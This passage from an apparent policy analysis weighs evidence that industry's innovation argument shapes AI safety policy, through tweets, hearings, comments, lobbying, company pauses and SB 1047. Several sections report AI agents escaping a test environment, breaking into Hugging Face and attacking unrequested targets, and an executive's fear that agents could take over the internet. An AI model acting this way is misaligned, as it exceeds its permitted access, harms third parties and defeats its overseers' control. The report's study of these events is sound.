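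The direction of influence poses a similar problem. When Schiff ran the comparison the other way, a standard deviation more tweets from Congress went with only 2.4% more from the public. He takes this as a sign that the public leads. But both comparisons use tweets from the same week, so they measure the same association, and their p-values are almost identical (0.003 and 0.002). The gap between the percentages could come from tweet volume alone. Congress posted only a handful of AI tweets a week, so its total can easily jump by a fifth, while a total of more than 30,000 public tweets seldom does.

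A second model gives better evidence of who leads whom, because it uses what each group posted in the two previous weeks. The public seemed to lead Congress in this model too, both on AI in general and on innovation, and its tweets accounted for about 9 to 10% of the variation in how much Congress tweeted about AI. Neither model includes outside events, such as a famous program beating a human champion, that might have prompted everyone to tweet.

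The trend over the three years contrasts with Schiff's headline result. Despite talk of innovation, the share of Congress's AI tweets about ethics rose from almost none to about half, overtaking the share about innovation. Among the public, it rose only from 5 or 6% to 8%. Members of Congress evidently learned to talk about AI ethics from someone other than the hashtag's users, who, as Schiff notes, probably differ from the academics and campaigners who work on the subject.

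The study therefore measures use well and reach moderately well, but only for three years before the current argument about safety rules began. It does not measure effect on policy, since a member who tweets about ethics can still vote against a bill. Its ethics keywords cover privacy and discrimination as well as safety, so concern about severe harm may have contributed little to the growth.

### Six Senate hearings

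Hearings record exchanges between witnesses and officials, which tweets seldom do. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analyzed the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, when Democrats controlled the chamber. She grouped statements from 15 hours of testimony by theme and found three beliefs that company witnesses voiced and senators took up: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies are building it on behalf of American values.

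Several witnesses made a mild form of the innovation argument. Christina Montgomery of IBM asked for "precision regulation" of particular uses of AI, so that Congress could reduce the risks without hindering innovation. Rijul Gupta, who runs a company that detects deepfakes, warned against copying China's state-driven approach and described America's as market-driven. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that a new law should not stop smaller companies, open-source developers and researchers from innovating. But at the same hearing he proposed a federal agency to license the most capable models, so he was asking Congress to regulate AI while exempting small developers.

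Leach's best evidence of an echo comes from claims about AI's benefits. At the first hearing, Altman said that AI might one day help with climate change and with curing cancer, but that current systems couldn't do so yet. At the second, Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, listed curing cancer and new technology against climate change among AI's "enormously productive uses", without repeating Altman's qualification.

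Another of her pairs fits less well. William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that the AI genie was already out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally testified at the third, so Booker wasn't echoing Dally. The genie is a cliché that both men could have picked up anywhere, as are many of the phrases that officials and companies share. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had signed a public call to pause AI development, gave the largest estimate of AI's benefits of any witness, at least $14 quadrillion.

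Blumenthal told the second hearing that he did not think a pause was "going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush. Leach attributes this view to a belief that AI is inevitable, which she argues lets legislators avoid hard questions. If she is right, the belief helps keep a pause off the agenda, because a senator who thinks a pause is impossible has no reason to ask whether it would be a good idea. But Blumenthal may simply have judged correctly how his colleagues would vote. He did not say that a pause would harm innovation. He accepted the industry's account of AI's benefits but still supported regulation, and in September 2023 he and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed licensing for advanced models.

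Leach worked alone and is openly critical of the industry. She calls "AI" a marketing term and uses the word "misunderstandings" in her title. She guided her coding with Lukes's idea that power can shape what people want, so she was looking for the pattern she reports. She doesn't count how often each theme came up or how often senators disagreed with witnesses.

Her figures for the witnesses are also inconsistent. She says that 21 people testified, but that industry representatives made up ten of sixteen participants. Ten of 21 is just under half, which is hard to reconcile with her description of the participants as overwhelmingly from industry. Her list labels Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio as partly industry, although both are academics who have argued for much stricter rules. The hearings are still good evidence that these arguments reached senators, who heard them at length from chief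 executives and repeated some of them. To show that the hearings had an effect, a researcher would have to find senators whose positions changed afterwards and compare them with similar senators who didn't attend.

### Letters about the AI Action Plan

In February 2025 the White House invited the public to suggest policies for a national AI Action Plan. OpenAI's reply, a nearly pure example of the threat-to-innovation frame, asked for the "freedom to innovate". It proposed a voluntary partnership between companies and the federal government. It also proposed relief from state AI laws, arguing that burdening American companies with them would benefit China.

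Anthropic cited the same rivalry with China that the other company had used to argue for fewer rules, but it argued for more testing. In its reply, it asked the government to build its own capacity to test powerful models for national security risks and to tighten export controls on advanced chips. A researcher who counted every mention of "China" in the letters as opposition to regulation would therefore misclassify Anthropic's letter.

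*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) quotes a coalition of consumer, labor and civil society groups who say that "Big Tech interests" wrote the resulting plan. Similar wording in the letters and the plan would not be enough to show this, because officials had used these terms first. Trump had signed his order against barriers to AI innovation in January, weeks before any company replied, and the officials who invited the letters asked how to keep burdensome requirements from hampering the private sector. Some of the similarity must come from the companies, which had good reason to describe what they wanted in the administration's language.

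Earlier lobbying may also have shaped the order, but evidence of that would have to come from before January 2025. A better test would be to look for requests that appeared in both a company's letter and the plan, but in nothing the administration had said before. Even those would only be possible cases of the company's influence, because other people may have asked for the same thing.

### What commenters cite

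Researchers can more easily measure whether companies back up what they tell the government. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from ten federal agencies. American agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments from anyone and consider them before deciding. The researchers used a language model to extract every source the commenters cited, then compared types of commenter, controlling for comment length.

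For a comment of typical length, their estimates work out roughly as follows:

| Commenter | Sources cited | Compared with businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 2.5 | 38% fewer |
| Businesses | 4.0 | |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 6.7 | 67% more |
| Government bodies | 8.6 | 115% more |
| Civil society organizations | 9.3 | 132% more |
| Universities | 9.6 | 140% more |

Businesses mostly cited websites. In comments of equal length, universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did. Tran and her colleagues started with a common worry called information capture, in which companies overwhelm regulators with more technical material than anyone can check. They found little support for it in the comments' citations.

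If a company cites few sources for its claim that a rule would slow innovation, an official who accepts the claim on trust may be yielding to what Bachrach and Baratz called "false" authority. Tran and colleagues suggest that industry's calls for "evidence-based policymaking" may be a way to delay regulation, given how little evidence companies cite themselves.

That goes beyond their data. A start-up that reports what an audit would cost it gives the agency evidence nobody else has, so it has no source to cite. A civil society group that cites nine articles may have chosen only ones that agree with it. The researchers did not record what each citation was for or whether each comment supported the rule, so their figures don't show how well companies back up the innovation argument in particular.

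Trade associations also speak for companies, and they cited more than three times as many legal sources as businesses did and more than twice as many government sources. Tran and colleagues suspect that the two divide the work, with firms describing their experience and associations making the legal case. Counting only the firms' letters would therefore underestimate how much evidence the industry supplies.

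Some commenters cite their own material as evidence. About half of business comments of typical length did so, but this didn't reliably distinguish companies from other commenters. Thirty-eight organizations, including companies, universities and civil society groups, accounted for 55% of all self-citations. Of the research that businesses cited as their own, 64% had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38% for universities.

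The way the researchers selected comments affects what their study can show about the agenda. They kept only requests that led to a government response, such as a report or guidance, because a response suggested that the agency had taken the comments seriously. The sample therefore omits any case in which an agency asked about mandatory testing, received complaints about innovation and dropped the matter, which is the kind of non-decision this debate is about. The researchers also removed attachments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals, and near-identical letters from organized campaigns. These choices were reasonable for a study of citations, but they exclude much of the public.

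Tran and colleagues also did not measure whether the comments changed anything. The research they summarize on other subjects is mixed. Jason and Susan Yackee and others have found that agencies respond to comments and that businesses have more influence on final rules than other commenters. Alexander Love studied 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it changed nothing in the binding text. He thinks that agencies often acknowledge comments to protect themselves in court. An official who repeats a company's argument in a document may be doing so for the same reason, and may then reject the argument.

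### What people close to the process say

Much lobbying leaves no public record, so for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed people who see it. In January and February 2024, they held 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics, and experts at think tanks and advocacy groups, most of them American, and asked how companies were influencing AI policy in the United States. Interviewees named agenda-setting in 15 interviews, more than any other method. They named direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, in 13 and influence over academic research in 10.

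It would be easy to read this as 15 experts out of 17 saying that the innovation argument keeps safety rules off the agenda. They said something much looser. Wei and colleagues use "agenda-setting" for many ways of steering a discussion, including these:

- claims that regulation would cost America its race with China
- voluntary safety policies that companies offer as a model for legislation
- measures of harm that leave out the problems a company would rather not discuss
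- workshops at which companies tell officials what the main risks are

The paper cites two of the interviews for the claim that companies set safety against innovation, one with an executive at an American advocacy group and one with an employee of a European think tank. It cites one interview, with grantmakers at a foundation, for the arms race with China. Other interviewees may have agreed without giving an example, but the number of interviews that bear directly on the innovation argument is closer to three than to fifteen.

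The interview method may have raised the count. The researchers showed each interviewee a table of possible means of influence and asked which were most relevant. People recognize more items on a list than they would think of on their own, and a broad item like agenda-setting is easy to agree with. The researchers found interviewees through lists of experts, web searches and personal referrals. They sought a range of political views but approached nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. A sample like this is useful for learning how influence might work, but not for estimating what share of all experts believe it works that way.

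A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to fight "in the technical weeds", where they know far more than anyone arguing with them. Culpepper's account of quiet politics would predict this. An expert at a technical research organization thought that the biggest channel of influence was the impression that the whole industry agreed, since governments tend to defer to a consensus. A policy executive at a European think tank said that the time before anyone drafts a proposal may matter most, because it determines what the law will look like.

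The interviews also complicate David Sacks's charge that Anthropic seeks strict rules at the expense of start-ups. Most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed feared instead that companies would obtain weak rules or none. The use of regulation against competitors came up in only three interviews. One economist thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when training a leading model could cost a billion dollars anyway.

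Most interviewees did not believe that the industry had already captured American AI policy. The researchers also warn that accusations of capture can be premature while the debate continues. The interviews date from early 2024, before most of the events that critics now point to, so they show what informed people expected rather than what followed.

### The argument in the news

Birhane and colleagues tried to measure industry influence by coding 100 news articles. They listed 27 "mechanisms" of capture, from lobbying and bribery to moving work to countries with weaker laws, and marked where each appeared. They also recorded the arguments people in the articles used to justify their actions. The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles. Complaints about red tape appeared in 15, and talk of competitiveness in 12.

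Those percentages combine two very different sets of articles. The researchers took 25 from a collection they had built while discussing regulatory capture. The other 75 were Reuters stories about AI regulation from the months around three international AI summits between 2023 and 2025.

| | Collected by the researchers (25) | Reuters (75) |
|---|---|---|
| "Regulation stifles innovation" | 24% | 13% |
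| "Red tape" | 28% | 11% |
| Lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Officials moving to or from industry | 24% | 5% |

Lobbying appears in two-fifths of the first set of articles and almost none of the second, so the results depend largely on how the articles are chosen. The Reuters figure is the better guide to ordinary coverage. Roughly one in eight Reuters stories about AI regulation contained the argument, which makes it common but not dominant. Because that is only about ten stories, the true share could be anywhere from about 7% to 23%.

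The researchers class ten of their 27 mechanisms as influence over knowledge and public debate. Some are things companies do, such as funding research, running advertising campaigns, exaggerating what AI can do or playing down its risks. Two describe how arguments spread into politics. One is the "conflation" of private interests with the public good. The other, "government adopting industry framing", applies when officials repeat industry's position, or consider only that one, while belittling others. This second mechanism appeared together with talk of competitiveness in eight articles and with the claim about innovation in five.

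This label comes closest to what we would want to know, but applying it means assuming that the official got the argument from industry. A minister who says that strict rules would lead to job losses may have heard it from a company, read it in an economic study or believed it since university, and we can seldom tell which from a news story. Coding the statement as "industry framing" leaves no record of the minister's own reasons. Under these rules, it is hard to see how an official could sincerely oppose an AI regulation and not count as captured. The coders judged only 11 of the 75 Reuters stories to be free of capture.

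The two coders also had trouble applying the list. They coded every article separately, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same ones for 44 and none of the same ones for 35. They then discussed each disagreement until they agreed. This removes slips, but it doesn't show that a different team would have reached the same answers.

Birhane and colleagues want policymakers to treat corporate capture as an emergency, and they acknowledge that several foundations, including the MacArthur Foundation and Luminate, support the lead author's laboratory. Neither their position nor this funding makes their counts wrong. They also state that the study does not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. The study does provide decent evidence that the argument is used, and some evidence that officials and companies use similar language.

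### Counting lobbyists

According to figures from Public Citizen that Wei and colleagues report, the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, and industry had hired 85% of those at work in 2023. Public Citizen is a consumer advocacy group that campaigns against corporate influence, but the imbalance is large enough that some bias in the counting would still leave industry with a large majority. One interviewee said that 77% of the registered meetings on AI held by senior members of the European Commission in 2023 were with industry.

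The number of lobbyists working on AI shows who has access to policymakers, but not what they argue for. Lobbyists for a chipmaker may want subsidies, those for a film studio may want stricter copyright rules, and both count as industry lobbyists working on AI. ChatGPT was released at the end of 2022, so almost everything to do with AI more than doubled the following year, including the number of bills relevant to lobbyists. If companies hire more lobbyists whenever Congress takes an interest in regulation, lobbying will rise along with the number of safety proposals on the agenda, even if each lobbyist makes every proposal a little less likely to pass.

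None of the studies has data on what is said in private meetings. Wei and colleagues write that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. If so, studies of tweets, hearings and published comments all underestimate how often companies use the innovation argument, because they cover only public statements.

### Election spending

Companies and their owners can also try to influence who gets elected. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would give money to candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who "aim to kill America's advanced technological future". The firm thus made agreement with the innovation argument a condition of its support. One person interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that many elected officials took the announcement as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI, even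 before the firm had spent much.

Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg have since backed super PACs with larger sums, pledging tens of millions of dollars for "industry-friendly policies", according to Birhane and colleagues. A super PAC is a committee that may spend unlimited amounts on an election as long as it doesn't coordinate with a candidate. In February 2026, by contrast, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

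A donor's wealth is a poor guide to which policies a donation will advance. According to Birhane and colleagues, Elon Musk gave $250 million to groups supporting Donald Trump before the 2024 election. Musk had publicly backed SB 1047 in August 2024, but his donations didn't advance that kind of rule, and Trump went on to rescind Biden's order on AI.

Counting which of these groups' candidates won in November 2026 would say little about their influence, because groups like to back people who are going to win. Suppose that a super PAC supports 20 candidates, 16 of them in safe seats with a 95% chance of winning and four in even races. Without any help, about 17 of them should win:

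16 × 0.95 + 4 × 0.5 = 17.2

If 18 win, the group can advertise a 90% success rate, though its money gained it less than one seat. A fairer test would be to compare close races where it spent heavily with similar races where it didn't, and then look at how the winners vote on AI. Any one year will have few such races.

Groups that spend on elections don't have to make the innovation argument to voters, either. Fairshake, a super PAC funded by cryptocurrency companies, spent heavily in 2024 on advertisements that mostly didn't mention cryptocurrency. An AI group can likewise attack a sponsor of safety rules over immigration or taxes. Voters may remove her without ever hearing the claim that her bill threatened innovation, but her colleagues will know that the group spent against her because of the bill.

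Most of the effect may be on those colleagues. The legislator in the earlier example worked on a testing bill because she expected a benefit of 4 and weighed the effort at only 2. Suppose she now sees a 10% chance that a super PAC will spend against her, and counts that as a loss of 30. The expected loss of 3 brings the total against the bill to 5, so she drops it. There was a 90% chance that the super PAC would spend nothing on her race, in which case no record of election spending would show its influence on her. A group on the other side can reverse her decision, also without leaving a spending record. If she also sees a 5% chance of help that she values at 30, her expected benefit rises to 5.5, and she takes up the bill again.

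## Safety demands inside the AI companies

AI companies can adopt most safety proposals without a law. They can give their safety researchers more computing power, delay a training run or withhold a finished model, and their employees sometimes ask them to. Managers who refuse can argue, as opponents of a testing bill do, that the work would take too long, that customers would go elsewhere, or that a rival would develop the technology first. The rival they cite is as likely to be another American company as China.

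Most of the evidence comes from statements that companies chose to publish and from employees who chose to talk, many of whom had just resigned. People who resign may be more critical than their colleagues. Suppose that 30 of a company's 100 safety researchers think it neglects their work and ten of them leave, while five of the other 70 leave for better jobs. Two-thirds of those who left are critics, compared with 30% of the original group. Employees who stay have reasons to keep quiet, since they may own shares and have to work with the people they would criticize.

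### Computers for the Superalignment team

OpenAI created its Superalignment team to find ways to control AI much more capable than people. According to the legal affairs site Lawfare, the company publicly pledged 20% of its computing resources to the work. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute" and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI dissolved the team almost immediately afterward.

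The Lawfare commentary concludes that OpenAI had stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously. Leike's account could also be explained by how the company divided its computing power. The same chips can train a product, serve customers or test a safety method, and a manager who always favors the use with a deadline and paying customers can leave long-term research short of computing power without deciding that it is unimportant. Leike wanted more computing power for securing the next generations of models, according to The Decoder, and those models had no customers yet.

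As the team's co-leader, Leike knew what it had requested and received. By his own account, he had also long disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about priorities. His public statements don't describe a manager refusing a request because safety would slow innovation, so they are better evidence of what lost out than of why. By August, Fortune (2024) had named eight more people who had left, including the cofounder John Schulman. Their departures make a purely personal quarrel less likely, though some of these people may have had better offers.

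### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was a set of if-then commitments. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, the company had to have stricter safeguards in place. PC Gamer quotes the original text, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. In February 2026 the company removed that pledge. The new version of the policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

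Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the change:

- Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but even an extensive laboratory trial left the real danger uncertain.
- One company might be unable to provide the safeguards that later models would need. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research institute, which called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".
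- The political climate had turned against regulation, and policy now gave priority to competitiveness and growth.

It also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, according to Firstpost.

The first reason is unrelated to innovation. If the third is right, the argument in Washington affects safety decisions inside an AI company, because officials who put competitiveness first have not required Anthropic's rivals to pause, and Anthropic would fall behind if it paused alone. That is plausible, but a company that withdraws its own promise has an obvious motive to blame the government.

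Anthropic says the old policy led it to build stronger safeguards, which it activated in May 2025 at what it calls reasonable cost. The internal rule therefore worked while it was affordable, and the company dropped the pledge before it became expensive. Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, but thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders thought it had broken a commitment. They asked why any other company should make such a promise if Anthropic couldn't keep it.

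The competitive argument against pausing alone is a prisoner's dilemma, the comparison made in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Suppose that two companies each choose whether to pause, and that the outcomes are worth this much to the first:

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| First company pauses | 3 | 0 |
| First company continues | 4 | 2 |

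Each company does better by continuing, whether or not its rival pauses. Both therefore continue and get 2 each, though they would get 3 each by pausing together. A penalty of 3 for continuing would reduce the first company's payoffs in the bottom row to 1 and −1, and both companies would pause.

A company that believes this argument should welcome a rule that binds all its competitors. If it opposes such a rule, it needs another reason, such as competition from foreign companies that the rule would not cover. Anthropic has been consistent on this point. Dawn reports that in June 2026 the company said a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" but would accomplish much less than an agreement among several.

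The table's value of 0 for pausing alone is debatable, however. Pausing alone may be worth a lot if the company that pauses was the one most likely to cause a disaster. If it were worth 2.5, a company whose rival continues would do better to pause than to continue.

### "Pacing the Frontier" and Amodei's essay

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support work with other countries on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures by 2 August, including those of senior staff such as Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, both OpenAI and Anthropic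 endorsed the letter.

Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the letter's signatories wanted the means to slow development if that ever became necessary. They did not ask their employers to stop anything, so nobody had to answer the objection that stopping would lose time or customers. That probably made the letter easier to sign and endorse. It appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, but the organizers may have started earlier, since 1,200 signatures from competing companies are a lot to collect in a week.

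Chief executives then began to discuss slowing down, as employees had. Siddiqui (2026) reported on 11 September, in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, that Sam Altman had told OpenAI's staff the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. The next day, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace.

Amodei wrote that he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and because the OpenAI agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He also promised that coordination would gain time "without sacrificing commercial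 advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He thus accepted that safety should not weaken a company's competitive position, and proposed to meet that condition by slowing every company.

Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk agreed with Amodei, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. Altman also promised to let independent evaluators work inside OpenAI. Musk later qualified his support, saying that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding back a release would do little about Amodei's first worry, because companies use unreleased models to build the next ones.

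Evaluators also got less access than promised. According to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, they did not get the full access of an employee, partly because the companies had intellectual property to protect.

Critics saw self-interest in the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to go public. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* predicted that the resulting rules would stifle new competitors. Both objections could be right even if Amodei's fears are sincere.

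### When the companies did stop

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic several times delayed or stopped work that mattered to them commercially:

| What the company stopped | What came before |
|---|---|
| OpenAI paused frontier training in the summer | Its agents escaped a test environment and attacked other companies |
| OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September | Further security incidents, including an agent that reached a public chatbot during a training task |
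| OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September | Its researchers raised concerns during testing |
| Anthropic moved the start of its next model's main training from November to January | No incident, according to Amodei |

Incidents are the best-supported explanation for the first two pauses. Altman said that the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to stop training, and Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company also moved resources to safety. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports a link between the September pause and later incidents. Neither company cited a legal requirement as its reason for any of the four decisions.

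*The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (Moveable Feed, 2026) describes how researchers objected to GPT-6.1 Astra before the public could use it. This is the strongest case for the influence of internal argument. But the researchers objected after a summer of attacks by AI agents, which made it hard for managers to dismiss such warnings as speculative. Incidents may have influenced Anthropic too, since Amodei had written in September that every leading company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it.

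He called Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If Anthropic was three months ahead, a six-week delay would use up about 46% of its lead. Smaller research projects continued during the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). If they made up a third of the lost time, the loss would fall to about 31% of the lead.

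Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that outsiders cannot check the original schedule. It still argues that Anthropic did change its schedule, because the company had disclosed a delay to investors in October, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost" but gives no figure. It was short of computing power that month and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company in that position may lose less by pausing training if it can use the chips to serve customers.

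Anthropic has also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable, and it wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on everyone. It is thus willing to accept a delay four to six times as long if its rivals must accept it too. Some of that gap may reflect caution about an experiment, but the gap gives a rough idea of how much competition limits what one company will do alone.

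### OpenAI's position on regulation

OpenAI has changed its public position on regulation more than once. In 2023 Altman asked senators to create an agency that would license the most capable models. The company opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, and in 2025 it asked the White House for a voluntary partnership and relief from state laws. In September 2026, according to Reuters, it called for mandatory national safety rules.

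OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published that November, proposes thresholds for how far AI may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The statement does not specify who would enforce this. OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a lower score is better. But according to InfoCom, Pachocki concedes that scores are hard to compare between laboratories, and outsiders cannot verify the ones OpenAI has published.

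OpenAI may have changed its view because of new evidence. Its own agents had attacked other companies, and it had found that more capable models were harder to monitor. Altman admitted in a post that limits were "not a natural position for me to be excited about" (quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026).

OpenAI may instead have been following its interests. After the breach it needed to win back trust, and a national rule would slow its rivals as well as itself and might replace stricter state laws. Companies can also have ordinary reasons to want regulation. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, said that businesses benefit from knowing "what the rules of the road are" (White, in *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers*).

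Both readings fit the change in 2026, but the evidence reading fits 2025 less well, because OpenAI asked for less regulation even though models had become more capable since Altman's testimony. OpenAI could have opposed a patchwork of state laws and still wanted a federal license, but it proposed a voluntary partnership instead. A new administration hostile to regulation explains the 2025 change better than anything OpenAI is known to have learned about risk.

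### Non-decisions in a private company

None of the three episodes is clearly a non-decision. OpenAI decided in the Superalignment team's favor when it announced the 20% pledge, and if Leike is right, the team lost out later, when managers allocated the chips. Anthropic openly decided to remove its pledge and published its reasons. Two of the companies whose employees signed the letter endorsed it.

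The test also fits companies badly. In a legislature, a committee chair can withhold a hearing and keep a proposal from the majority that would have voted on it. A chief executive both controls the agenda and makes the decision, so ignoring a request for a pause is almost the same as rejecting it. Employees also accept that managers set priorities, which Bachrach and Baratz would call authority. The relationship becomes one of power when a researcher keeps quiet because she fears losing her job or her shares. People outside the company who would suffer from an accident have no way to put a demand on its agenda.

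Researchers have an advantage that most citizens lack, because AI companies compete to hire them. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. This power over companies resembles the structural power of business over government, because managers fear losing scarce staff much as officials fear losing investment. Some recruits may name a safety practice just to please their new employer, but the effect on rivals could be the same.

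The hardest condition to check is whether a proposal would have advanced without the innovation argument. Rival laboratories are a poor comparison because they hire from one another and react to one another's announcements. Better evidence would be a record of the pauses and tests that employees requested, how managers answered, and the requests that employees drafted but never sent. Embedded evaluators could collect this record if companies gave them the promised access.

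## California's SB 1047 and later state laws

Legislatures publish drafts, votes and letters, while companies seldom publish the requests they turn down. For California's SB 1047, the legislative records show which provisions changed, when, and what people had asked for beforehand.

State Senator Scott Wiener published an outline of the bill in September 2023 and introduced it in February 2024. It covered AI models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and $100 million to train. In July 2024 the bill would have made developers of such models:

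- adopt a safety and security protocol, a plan for testing whether a model could cause a catastrophe and for preventing one
- be able to shut down models under their control
- report safety incidents within 72 hours

The bill defined a catastrophe as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. A new agency, the Frontier Model Division, would have helped set the standards. The state could have sued a developer whose protocol was inadequate, even if nobody had been hurt.

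The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May, according to California Compute, a website critical of the bill's defeat. The Assembly passed an amended version by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted it by 30 to 9 the next day, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Opposition in the Senate rose from one vote to nine even though the bill had become milder. If senators had been judging only what the bill required, opposition should have shrunk. The campaign against the bill may have influenced some senators, but so may party loyalty, which tends to matter more once a bill is well known.

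### The August amendments

On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, and offered to support the bill if legislators changed it. The committee made many of the changes in mid-August. Anthropic had given more than one reason for most of them:

| Change in August | Anthropic's innovation argument | Anthropic's other objection |
|---|---|---|
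| Legislators abolished the Frontier Model Division and gave some of its powers to another agency | The division might harm start-ups or impede "innovation in general" | Its mandate was vague, and it had no experience of building such models |
| The state could take far fewer companies to court before any harm occurred | Companies needed room to experiment | Officials might enforce safety measures that do not work |
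| Developers owed "reasonable care" instead of "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe | Strict standards would come too early for a new field | Nobody yet knew which tests could provide that assurance |

Someone who cared only about safety could have accepted everything in the right-hand column. If the science of testing is immature, a law that prescribes specific tests may lock companies into bad ones. People were making the innovation argument when legislators weakened the bill, but this objection about testing explains the same amendments about as well. Anthropic would have had to obey the law, so it had a commercial motive for making both arguments.

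The committee did not accept every complaint about burdens. In a second letter, on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) listed requests that legislators had not met. The bill still made cloud companies check the identity of large customers, set a short deadline for reporting incidents, and included whistleblower protections that Anthropic thought too broad. It also made developers hire auditors, although they could ignore the auditors' recommendations. Anthropic placed the amended bill about halfway between its own version and the original. It now thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" and said its concerns about innovation were "greatly reduced".

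Some of the better-known letters came too late to have caused the amendments. Eight Democratic members of Congress wrote to Governor Newsom on 15 August, the day the bill left the committee, and OpenAI wrote to Wiener six days later. But OpenAI had been talking to Wiener's staff for months, so it may have influenced the amendments in ways its letter does not show. Representative Lofgren, one of the eight, had also written to Wiener on 7 August, early enough to influence the committee (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

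Four days after the eight Democrats wrote to Newsom, two of them wrote to the speaker of the Assembly. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) credited Wiener with "great improvements", including a new requirement for public reports, but still asked the Assembly to reject the bill. In their view, the amendments had not answered the main objections: that the evidence was too thin, that Congress should handle the subject, and that the bill would harm open-source development.

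### Which claims about the bill were accurate

Opponents of SB 1047 made predictions about California's economy and claims about what the bill said, often in the same letter. In August 2024, readers could check the claims about the bill against its text, but they couldn't yet check the economic predictions.

The shutdown duty caused the most confusion. California's chamber of commerce approvingly reported Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li's argument that a "kill switch" would hold back students and academic researchers (CalChamber, 2024). Wiener (2024) pointed out in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, a reply to Representative Lofgren, that a developer only had to be able to shut down models in its own possession, not copies of an open model that other people had downloaded. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon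 Valley* (2024) also described the duty as covering models that companies directly control.

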